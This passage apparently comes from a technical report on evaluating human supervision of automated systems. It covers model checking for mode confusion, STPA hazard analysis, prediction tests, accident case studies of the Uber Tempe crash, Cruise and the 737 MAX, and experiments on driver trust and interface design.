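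### Comparing the machine with the supervisor's beliefs

Engineers can search for such mismatches before anyone uses the machine. They describe the machine as a state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. They write a second state machine for what the supervisor believes. Software then runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and reports any after which their states don't match. This exhaustive search is called model checking.

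Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, demonstrated the method on an incident from a NASA simulator study. An airline captain had set the autopilot of an MD-88 to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. Near that altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode that levels the aircraft off, which cancelled the separate instruction to stop at 5,000 feet. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This ended the levelling-off mode as well, so nothing remained to stop the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute and levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

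Rushby's model of the autopilot has two variables, the climb mode and whether the altitude limit is armed. His model of the pilot has one, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. The two models agree if the pilot expects a stop exactly when the limit is armed or the aircraft is levelling off. The software took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence of three events that breaks this rule: the pilot arms the limit, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot changes the climb mode.

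Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this fault by examining a model by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby added the repair to his model, the software found a new surprise, in which telling the aircraft to hold its present altitude now cancelled the limit. He reversed that part of the repair, and the software found that pressing the limit button a second time might not stop the aircraft from levelling off. After one more change, the software explored all seven reachable states without finding a disagreement. Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, so his results demonstrate the method but are little evidence about the aircraft.

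Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a similar method, which also combines a model of the machine with a model of its user. They search for three kinds of state. In an "error" state, the user's model gives the wrong mode. In a "blocking" state, the machine allows a change that the user doesn't know about, and in an "augmenting" state, the user expects a change that the machine doesn't allow. PX4 may have an augmenting state. After most faults, the drone holds its position for a set delay before it returns or lands, so that the pilot can take over. Moving the sticks during that delay doesn't give the pilot control, and the pilot has to switch modes instead.

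### A robot that leaves HOLD

Suppose a supervisor puts a delivery robot in HOLD so that a technician can free a jammed wheel. The supervisor believes the robot will stay in HOLD until she releases it. But if it loses its connection for five seconds, it leaves HOLD and drives to a parking place to avoid blocking the pavement.

The robot has three modes, DRIVE, HOLD and PARK, and its connection is either up or down. At any time, the supervisor believes either that it is in DRIVE or that it is in HOLD. To keep the example small, assume that losing the connection has no effect in DRIVE, and that her belief changes only when the robot confirms a command. The rule to check is that the robot is in HOLD whenever she believes it is.

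| Time | Event | Robot's mode | Supervisor's belief | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | She sends HOLD and the robot confirms it | HOLD | HOLD | Yes |
| 20 s | The connection drops | HOLD | HOLD | Yes |
| 25 s | Five seconds pass without a connection | PARK | HOLD | No |

There are 12 combinations of mode, connection and belief (3 × 2 × 2). Starting from a connected robot in DRIVE, the search can reach six of them, and two of those six break the rule. One is the last row of the table. The other occurs if the connection returns but the supervisor has not yet read the new mode. A robot that sets off at 25 seconds, moving at 2 metres per second, could be up to 6 metres away by 28 seconds, while a frozen picture still shows it beside the technician.

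The search doesn't require data on how often connections fail. A field trial could run for weeks without a five-second connection loss during a HOLD, and would then miss the problem.

### Three possible repairs

The designers could change the logic so that HOLD lasts until the supervisor releases it. The search then reaches only four combinations, and all of them satisfy the rule. But a robot that permanently loses its connection will stay on the pavement until someone collects it. The designers might therefore keep the five-second limit for stops that the robot makes by itself. They would have to give those stops a different name so that HOLD has only one meaning.

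The console could also show the pending transition, with a message such as "Leaves HOLD in 5 s". Because the connection is down, the console has to run this countdown itself, and the countdown can be wrong. If only the messages from the robot are failing, the console counts down while the robot stays in HOLD. If only the messages to the robot are failing, the robot prepares to leave HOLD while the supervisor still has a live picture, and she sees no countdown unless the robot reports its own timer. She can't cancel the move in either case, and five seconds is barely enough time to phone the technician. A light and a sound on the robot would warn the technician directly.

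Rushby tested a display by modelling a forgetful pilot whose belief could change at any moment, but who checked an indicator light before every action. With the light, the software found no disagreement. However, Rushby required the pilot and the autopilot to agree only immediately after the pilot acted. This requirement is too lenient for the delivery robot, which can drive off while its supervisor does nothing. An evaluator should require agreement for as long as anyone might be within reach of the robot.

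Training teaches the supervisor the missing rule without changing the robot. The two state machines then agree, provided that she notices the lost connection, remembers a rule she rarely needs and keeps track of five seconds. Training is the quickest fix for robots already in use, but also the most demanding for supervisors. Rushby, quoted by Bredereke and Lankenau, argued that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately.

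Changing the logic is the best repair here because it is the only one that works even if nobody notices anything within five seconds. Adding the light and sound would still be sensible, since the robot may start moving by itself in other situations.

### Whose beliefs to model

Bredereke and Lankenau tested the method on a larger system, a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user drives with a joystick. Their search covered about 100,000 states. All of these searches depend on an accurate model of what the supervisor believes.

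They found one problem just by writing the model. The user can't see obstacles behind his head, so the chair may brake or swerve for no visible reason. The software found two more. The user could give a second command before feeling the effect of the first, and he wrongly believed that the chair couldn't turn its wheels while standing still. In a tight space, a user with this belief may hit an obstacle because he waits until the chair is moving to steer.

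Bredereke and Lankenau distinguish four sources of mode confusion. People can have incorrect knowledge of the machine, leave out something relevant when they simplify that knowledge, fail to perceive an event, or lose track of the current mode. Training can correct the knowledge, but it can't help users see what is behind them. For that problem, Bredereke and Lankenau suggest a light that shows when the wheelchair is avoiding an obstacle.

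They also argue that a user's beliefs don't have to match the machine exactly, as long as the machine never does anything the user has ruled out and never fails to do anything the user considers certain. A supervisor who knows that a robot will leave within the next minute isn't surprised when it leaves after 40 seconds. This is a reasonable definition of surprise, but a poor standard for safety on its own. Someone who believes that the robot might do anything will never be surprised, but also can't tell a technician whether it is safe to approach.

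The study's main weakness is that its only user was Lankenau himself, who had seen the wheelchair's source code. One expert was enough for the researchers' aim of showing that the method was feasible. But their proof that no further mode confusions remained applies only to him, and only while his beliefs stay the same. An evaluator could instead take beliefs from the training manual, which all supervisors share, and from interviews with several supervisors.

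Models that contain only modes also leave out speed, distance and most timing. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined model checking with a simulation of pilots and automation over time to find problems early in design. For the delivery robot, the search would find the three events that end HOLD, and a simulation could show whether the technician has time to get clear.

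### Walkthroughs and hazard analysis

A walkthrough can reveal hidden states without mathematics. An evaluator takes a few supervisors through a scenario one event at a time. After each event, the evaluator asks what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next, and the supervisors point to the part of the display that gives the answer. If they have to answer from memory, the evaluator has found a possible hidden state. *Automation* (2003), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, can serve as a checklist. It says that automation should keep users informed of its mode, intent and failures, and allow manual override.

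The evaluator must know the correct answers, which may be hard to work out when several faults interact. PX4's *Failsafe Simulation* provides them by running the drone's own fallback code, including its delays, in a web browser. For example, a pilot can predict what the drone will do when one fault triggers a return and another triggers a landing, then check the prediction in the simulation. The drone lands, because PX4 takes the more severe action.

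System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that also covers the organisation around the machine. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion*, applied it to this problem. Analysts define the harm they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. They then look for reasons why each could happen. For HOLD, the four ways might look like this:

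| How the command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The supervisor thinks the robot is already in HOLD |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | She holds the robot on a railway crossing |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The technician approaches before the robot confirms HOLD |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | HOLD ends after five seconds without a connection |

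Analysts who look for the reasons behind the last row may learn that a site manager requested automatic parking after complaints about blocked pavements, and that nobody told the supervisors. Model checking would not reveal this because neither state machine includes the manager.

STPA depends on analysts thinking of the right scenarios, which they sometimes fail to do. Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair to the MD-88 might have side effects, but it was Rushby's software that found the one involving altitude hold. The two methods work well together if analysts use STPA to decide what belongs in the model and then use software to search the combinations.

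### Asking people what the robot will do next

In a prediction test, participants watch a robot until the evaluator pauses the simulation, then say what the robot will do next. The questions resemble SAGAT's projection questions, but the evaluator picks pause points that test knowledge of the machine's logic, including fallbacks that a normal session might never trigger. The wording should not give away the answer, so "Where will the robot be in ten seconds?" is better than "Will the robot leave HOLD?"

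Robots usually continue what they are doing, so evaluators should score changes of behaviour separately. If the robot changes its behaviour in only four of 40 clips, a participant who scores 37 out of 40 may have missed three of the four changes. Evaluators should also separately score the bad plans that remote assistants have to catch. They should ask participants how sure they are of each answer.

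Showing people the outcome teaches them the rule, so evaluators should withhold the outcome until the end or test each fallback only once per person. Testing once per person makes large samples expensive because each additional answer requires another supervisor. If 24 supervisors each face the HOLD problem once and all answer correctly, the error rate among similar supervisors could still be as high as about 12% (at 95% confidence).

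The answers can also improve the formal search. If 15 of the 24 say that the robot will stay in HOLD, that belief belongs in the state machine that represents the supervisor's mental model, even if the manual contradicts it. But a correct answer shows only that someone knows the rule when asked. Rushby acknowledges that his method does not cover trouble recalling the right mental model or excessive demands on attention, and a prediction test given in quiet conditions has much the same gap. Evaluators can narrow it by pausing a busy simulation to ask the questions, or by leaving it running and recording whether the supervisor warns the technician in time.

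### Controllers without a list of modes

A robot controlled by a neural network (a learned policy) may have no list of modes to check. It might pick up a cup in morning light and knock it over in evening light, while the screen shows "RUNNING" both times. Rushby kept his model small by recording only whether the aircraft was near its target altitude, but with a learned policy, nobody knows in advance which details of an image can safely be ignored.

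Ordinary software usually surrounds such a policy and handles stopping, holding and restarting. Evaluators can still check this software exhaustively. The failure detectors that Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues published in 2025 would fit into it. If evaluators model the detector's alarm as an event that may occur at any moment, their search can show whether the supervisor would understand what the robot does after an alarm, but not whether the alarm will sound when the policy fails. The supervisor also can't tell from an alarm based on unusual network activity why the robot is in trouble.

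To test people's beliefs about the policy itself, an evaluator has to sample its behavior, for example by starting it many times from similar scenes and comparing the results with people's predictions. If the robot waits for a pedestrian in 70 of 100 runs and drives on in 30, a supervisor who is certain it will wait is mistaken, even in the runs where it does. People already reason about such odds, as some participants in the 2026 CSIRO tunnel study did when they gave a stuck robot time to free itself.

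Testing a sample of scenes can miss cases that an exhaustive search would find. Even if people correctly predict the robot's behavior in hundreds of scenes, the result applies only to similar scenes and the same software. Someone who had watched Waymo's cars for months and learned that they wait for school buses could have been right until the September 2025 software release. Evaluators should therefore repeat prediction tests after each release that changes the policy, even if every button and mode name stays the same.

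## Automation surprise in accidents and experiments

Formal searches and prediction tests can show that a supervisor's beliefs about a machine are wrong. Accidents and experiments show what happens when the machine then surprises the supervisor, including how long the supervisor takes to act and whether any useful action is still possible by then.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was an operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the car's data, published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

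The last column assumes braking at 0.92 g, which Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road. From 44 mph, the car would need about 21 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. To stop short of the pedestrian, the operator would have had to be braking that hard at least 1.1 seconds before the impact.

| Time before impact | What the car did | What it told the operator | Time left to start braking |
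|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the pedestrian and labelled her a vehicle | Nothing | Over 4 s |
| 5.2–2.7 s | Switched her label between "vehicle" and "other" | Nothing | About 4 s, falling to 1.6 s |
| 2.6 s | Labelled her a bicycle outside its path | Nothing | 1.5 s |
| 1.5 s | Labelled her "other" and planned to steer round her | Nothing | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Nothing | 0.1 s |
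| 0.2 s | Planned a gradual slowdown | A sound | None |

The operator looked down 6 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and looked up again about 1 second before the impact, so she was looking away for almost all of the time in which she could have stopped the car. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

The pedestrian was in the operator's line of sight throughout. The camera recordings show the pedestrian only 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the video suggests. An evaluator who judged the operator from the video alone would have thought her task nearly impossible.

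### The suppressed braking and the late alert

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then waited one second before acting, so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began, even though she was the main safeguard during it.

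After the delay, the car braked if braking within those limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

Alerting the operator at the start of the delay would have been better design, but it would have left only a tenth of a second to begin braking. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that even without the delay, braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before the crash would have led to an impact at just over 30 mph, largely because the braking could only build up slowly. Uber later raised this build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 22 mph.

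An earlier warning could have made more difference. According to a Volvo simulation, the company's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving the operator 1.4 seconds to start braking. If her response times followed the distribution used earlier for the delivery robot, with a median of 1.5 seconds, she would have had about a 45% chance of responding quickly enough to stop the car.

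In the simulation, Volvo's automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car also gave her time to walk out of its path. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. In the actual crash, both Volvo systems were off because Uber's design deactivated them whenever its own software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

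### Why the operator wasn't watching

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log shows no interaction at that point.

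Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that its software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But in the crash itself, she had to notice the danger without any prompt, on a route she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a failure to counter their complacency. Both conclusions are reasonable, because the operator broke a clear rule and people had known for decades that supervisors of reliable automation stop watching it.

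Uber had also made such lapses harder to catch. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew from two people per car to one, after a new tablet simplified the second person's job of recording unusual events. Managers rarely checked the videos of operators, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so the real number was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

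### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Nobody was in the Cruise car to take over, and the assistance staff were remote.

| Moment | What the car did | What remote staff could know | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before impact | Slowed slightly, then hit the woman | Probably nothing yet | Nothing in time |
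| First stop | Classified the collision as a side impact | That there had been a collision, if they were already connected | Tell the car to stay still, if the interface allowed it |
| Pull-over | Dragged her about 20 feet | One reportedly saw and heard the impact; another saw the car already pulling over | At best, shorten the movement |
| Final stop | Stayed where it was | That a person might be underneath | Call for help and pass on what they knew |

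The account of the car's movements comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises Exponent's finding that the car could not have predicted the first collision. Fortune (2024) reports that the car stopped after detecting the woman, then began to pull over with her pinned between its wheels.

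Pulling over after a minor side collision is usually sensible because it clears the road. Here it was disastrous because the software had misclassified the collision. In prepared answers for journalists, which The Autopian found in the report, Cruise claimed that the car "detected the pedestrian at all times". Even if that is true, the software failed to recognise that she was under the car.

It is less certain what the remote staff knew. According to an interviewer's notes quoted by The Autopian, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and said "you could see and hear the bumps". But Fortune (2024) later reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw that evening. Smith (2024) also pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's judgements of management, though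 the basic account of the dragging is not in dispute.

A faster interface would probably not have prevented the dragging. The car reached about 7 mph during the pull-over, and the movement lasted about four seconds if it sped up and slowed down evenly. Even if a remote assistant had already been watching and had responded in 1.5 seconds, with a half-second round-trip delay, the car would have covered about three-quarters of the distance before stopping, assuming it braked at 3 m/s². A much better safeguard would be to keep the car still after any collision with a person until someone has checked around and underneath it. The San Francisco car moved before anyone had time to assess the scene, whereas the car in Austin at least waited for a remote answer before driving on.

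The remote staff's observations could still have helped afterwards, because Cruise's crisis team had to work out for itself early the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. In early communications with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her. An evaluation of remote assistance should therefore test whether an assistant's report of an injury reaches the people who need it.

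### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor gave too high a reading for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This triggered software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail.

On the first flight, Lion Air 610, the captain's control column began shaking at take-off to warn of a stall that wasn't happening. The crew also had warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After they retracted the wing flaps, MCAS began moving the stabiliser. The captain could reverse the movement with a switch on his control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after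 take-off.

The crew could have stopped the movement with two cut-out switches between the seats. Another crew had used them the day before, when the same aircraft had the same fault, and had landed safely. But the pilots' manual didn't describe MCAS, and none of the alarms identified it. The previous crew also didn't mention the shaking column or their use of the switches in their log entry.

Knowing about MCAS was not always enough to prevent a crash. By the second crash, Boeing had told airlines to use the switches, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's manual wheel. They restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

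US investigators later found that Boeing had tested how pilots respond to an uncommanded stabiliser movement, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. A test of a robot's interface can easily have the same flaw. If a broken sensor would stop the robot, freeze its map and raise four alarms, a simulation should reproduce all these effects together.

### Separating the causes

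The three accidents had different causes, and a better interface would have helped in some cases much more than in others.

| Type of cause | Tempe | San Francisco | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | No alert until 0.2 s before impact | No check with remote staff before the car moved | Many alarms, none identifying MCAS |
| Software | Lost the pedestrian's track whenever her label changed | Mistook the type of collision | Acted repeatedly on one faulty sensor |
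| Training | Covered jaywalkers, but did not prevent inattention | Unclear from published accounts | Left out MCAS before the first crash |
| Management | One operator, few video checks, Volvo's braking off | Remote staff's knowledge didn't reach the crisis team in time | Approved a safety assessment that tested pilots without the other alarms |

To judge how much a cause mattered, an evaluator can ask whether fixing it alone would have changed the outcome. In Tempe, showing the changing labels on the tablet would not have helped an operator who wasn't looking at it. An audible alert at every change might have got the operator's attention, but it would also have gone off for many harmless objects, and operators might have learned to ignore it. Keeping the pedestrian's track would have addressed the underlying problem. In a simulation by Uber, software with this and other changes recognised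 the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

The interface mattered more on Lion Air 610 than in San Francisco, because the crew had several minutes to act and working cutout switches. A message that MCAS was moving the stabiliser might well have led them to use those switches. In San Francisco, the main fault was software that let the car move, and most of the harm was done within seconds.

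### Drivers who watched and still crashed

The Tempe operator was looking away. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a supervisor who watches the road is a reliable safeguard, using three experiments with 106 drivers on a track in Sweden. In two of the experiments, 76 people supervised a car that appeared to drive itself, although a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. They followed another car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes without trouble.

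All 76 drivers had learned beforehand that the system had limits and that they were responsible for intervening. The examples of these limits included objects in the lane. Sixteen drivers read instructions, and the other 60 had more detailed classroom training. During the drive, drivers who looked away too often or for too long received reminders.

Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car. The obstacle had been briefly visible from about 206 metres away, and came back into view about three seconds before the test car would reach it. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

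Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, broke the results down by group.

| Hands on the wheel | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Car | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Not required | Bag | 31 | 9 (29%) |
| Required | Car | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| Required | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |

Of the drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel, 30% still crashed, compared with 26% of the rest. The groups were too small to rule out an effect of the requirement. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a crash rate 17 percentage points lower with the requirement to one 25 points higher.

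The drivers may have waited because they trusted the car to act. Almost all of those who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected it to, despite what the researchers had told them. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, 21 (46%) crashed, while none of the 26 low-trust drivers did.

High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But high-trust drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. The groups therefore differed mainly in how long they took to decide to act after noticing the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the car to brake will let an obstacle grow larger in view before intervening. Ten of the 21 who crashed never started to steer, and none of them braked.

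This explanation is convincing, but the trust ratings are weaker evidence than the crash counts because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just hit a bag while waiting for the car to react may conclude that she trusted it. The track may also have encouraged drivers to wait, since there was no other traffic and a researcher was sitting in the back.

Attention during the drive still mattered. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road over the previous half hour. A supervisor who looks up in time for the emergency may therefore lack the expectations that steady watching would have built. For evaluators, a correct answer in training about what the machine can't do is poor evidence that a supervisor will act on that knowledge.

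### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people learn to wait because automation is reliable, more automation might make its failures harder to handle. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For example, a system that recommends a diagnosis has a lower degree of automation than one that also chooses and carries out the treatment.

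The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with the results. A correlation of 1 means the results always rose with automation, and −1 means they always fell.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 16 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
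| Manual performance after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |

More automation improved routine work but tended to harm awareness and performance after a failure. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. A similar change occurs in remote assistance when a car not only describes a blocked lane but also proposes a plan for the remote agent to approve.

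The result for failures is less certain than the one for routine work. It is based on nine experiments, and its p value of 0.031 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The failures were complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. A machine that fails silently could be harder to handle because its supervisor first has to notice the failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, raised the more basic objection that only four of the 18 experiments included people who weren't students, and that those four provide little evidence of the trade-off. Only one of the four measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also cited their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, where more automation improved the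 operators' situation awareness and did not affect their performance or workload.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the nuclear study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their objection has merit because the results that Jamieson and Skraaning listed for the study include no measure of manual performance after a failure. The four experiments are also weak evidence against the effect. One was probably the MIT study of four drones, whose groups were too small for a finding of no difference to be strong evidence.

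The critics are still right that results from students with a few hours' training may not apply to experts. The lumberjack effect gives evaluators a reason to test failures at every proposed degree of automation, but they shouldn't use the average correlation to predict how a trained remote assistant will perform.

### Why the first failure counts

A first-failure trial is the one in which a participant first encounters an unannounced automation failure. Only this trial measures surprise, because afterwards the participant knows that the machine can fail in this session. She will watch more closely, keep her hands nearer the controls and recognise the same fault sooner.

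*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* explains that estimating how people respond to a particular failure takes several repetitions, but repeating a few types of failure can make participants highly practised at them. Its experiment therefore used a wide range of failures, from gradual to abrupt. This is a good way to measure how well people can respond when they are prepared, but the results are probably a best case for people who expect nothing to go wrong.

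In the 2026 CSIRO tunnel study, at most 27 of the 108 runs could show how people respond to a first failure, because after the first tunnel each participant had good reason to expect another.

Comparing displays also takes more participants when each person is tested only once. Suppose a new display would halve the Swedish crash rate, from 28% to 14%. An evaluator would need about 130 people per display, or 260 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 30 people per display, the chance would be only about one in four. If ten trials from one person were as useful as single trials from ten people, 13 people per display would be enough for an 80% chance.

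Comparing different moments of failure also requires different drivers for each condition, because a person can experience a first failure only once. In *How Can I Trust You*, 40 drivers experienced a failure in their third drive, some near the beginning and others near the end.

Evaluators can learn more from each participant by measuring when she notices the failure, touches the controls and acts, instead of recording only whether she crashes. In the Swedish data, response times revealed differences between high-trust and low-trust drivers. Evaluators can also run further trials after the first failure, as long as they report those trials separately as responses by forewarned people. They should ask participants not to tell later ones what happened, so that the failure still surprises them.

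### Newer evidence on driver assistance

Some failures leave even attentive drivers too little time to respond. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 drivers used partial automation in a simulator. When the automated steering reached its limit in a bend, none of them kept the car out of the oncoming lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they had to move their hands to the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel may therefore help more with a sudden steering problem than it did with the visible obstacle in Sweden, where drivers had time to act but waited.

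The same drivers also experienced emergency braking for no reason. They were supposed to be able to override it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so, although half had received the kind of information found in a car's manual. An evaluator who only checked that the override existed would have missed this problem.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. In some, partial automation left drivers' workload at an unsuitable level, while in others workload was similar to that of manual driving. An evaluator therefore has to measure whether a particular system makes people inattentive rather than assume that it does.

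Surprise also remains a problem in cars already on the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's supervised driving software, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that some had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The regulator said it would examine whether drivers had any warning and enough time to respond. Investigators answered the same questions from the Tempe data, but Tesla's software is supervised by ordinary customers without an employer's training.

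The Swedish finding that people can see a problem and still wait probably applies to remote supervisors too, because it depends on what they expect rather than where they sit. How often they would wait is harder to predict. They can't feel a car swerve or brake as drivers can, but they are also in no danger themselves. A direct test would give each supervisor a long period of trouble-free work, then one unannounced failure of a kind described in training.

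## Comparing one interface with another

An evaluator can use the test of a single unannounced failure to compare two displays by giving half the supervisors the new display and half the old one. The value of the result depends on choices the evaluator makes before the first session.

### Building a fair comparison

If a company wants to know whether a new display helps its supervisors answer delivery robots' requests faster, it should compare that display with the current one, using the same robots, data and commands. Otherwise, the comparison will measure more than the display. In the MIT drone study, management by exception changed both the screen and who fired the weapons, so its higher scores can't be credited to the screen alone. The conditions in the Cranfield study also differed in more than the display, because the vest pointed to each hazard, while people using the screens had to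 find it themselves.

Everyone should also reach the same standard of skill before the test starts. Staff who have used the old display for two years will be quicker with it at first, even if the new one is better. Training people to a set standard works better than training them for a set number of minutes. In *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, Kaber had people repeat a practice drone mission until they completed every task and answered every question correctly.

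If each person tries both displays, half should start with the new one and half with the old one, which is called counterbalancing. If practice makes people 2 seconds faster in their second session and everyone starts with the old display, the new one will seem 2 seconds faster than it is. Practice effects of this kind also affected the RoboFlag comparison. Counterbalancing cancels the effect unless practice with one display helps more than practice with the other. The evaluator can check for that by looking at the first sessions separately.

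The evaluator should choose the main outcome in advance. If two displays are equally good and the evaluator tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.

Results from routine work and from failures should be reported separately because routine work can dominate the average. Suppose a new display cuts the response time for each of 99 routine requests from 12 seconds to 10, but raises it for one failure from 20 seconds to 35. The average falls from 12.1 to 10.3 seconds, even though the supervisor responds much more slowly to the failure, which matters most.

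### How many people a comparison needs

When each person uses both displays, the evaluator analyses the difference between that person's two average times. The number of people needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / D²

Here D is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of people's differences. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size D.

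Suppose average response times vary between people with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, and the correlation between a person's times on the two displays is 0.6. Then

s = 4 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 3.6 seconds

To detect a difference of 2 seconds when each person uses both displays, the evaluator needs 7.84 × 12.8 / 4, or about 25 people. A correction for small samples raises this to about 28, so 14 people would start with each display. If each person used only one display, the evaluator would need about 64 people per display, or 128 in total, because differences between people would obscure the difference between displays.

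The saving in participants depends on the correlation, which the evaluator has to estimate from a pilot study. If the correlation were 0.2, the evaluator would need just over 50 people. The saving disappears for first-failure trials.

### Maps and video in one picture

Many robot interfaces show video in one window and a map in another, so the operator has to work out how they fit together. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, tested a display that combines the two. It lays the map on the floor of a three-dimensional scene, raises the obstacles into walls, and places a model of the robot among them. The video appears on a panel in the direction the camera is facing.

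They compared it with separate windows in six experiments, each harder than the last. These are some of the results.

| Task | People | Separate windows | Combined display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a route with a real robot | 8 | 553 s; 83 collisions in total | 270 s; 6 collisions in total |
| Explore a simulated room | 30 per display | 17 could not finish | 9 could not finish |
| Find flags in a simulated maze with a movable camera | 44 per display | 250 s; 6.0 collisions each | 157 s; 0.6 collisions each |
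| Search a simulated cave for six minutes | 18 | 18.1 places identified | 21.1 places identified |
| Search a real building | 18 | 44.5 s to identify each object | 40.0 s to identify each object |

In the simulated room, people who finished with the combined display were 34% faster than those who finished with separate windows. This probably understates the combined display's advantage, because only 13 people finished with separate windows, compared with 21 with the combined display, and those 13 were presumably among the better drivers in their group.

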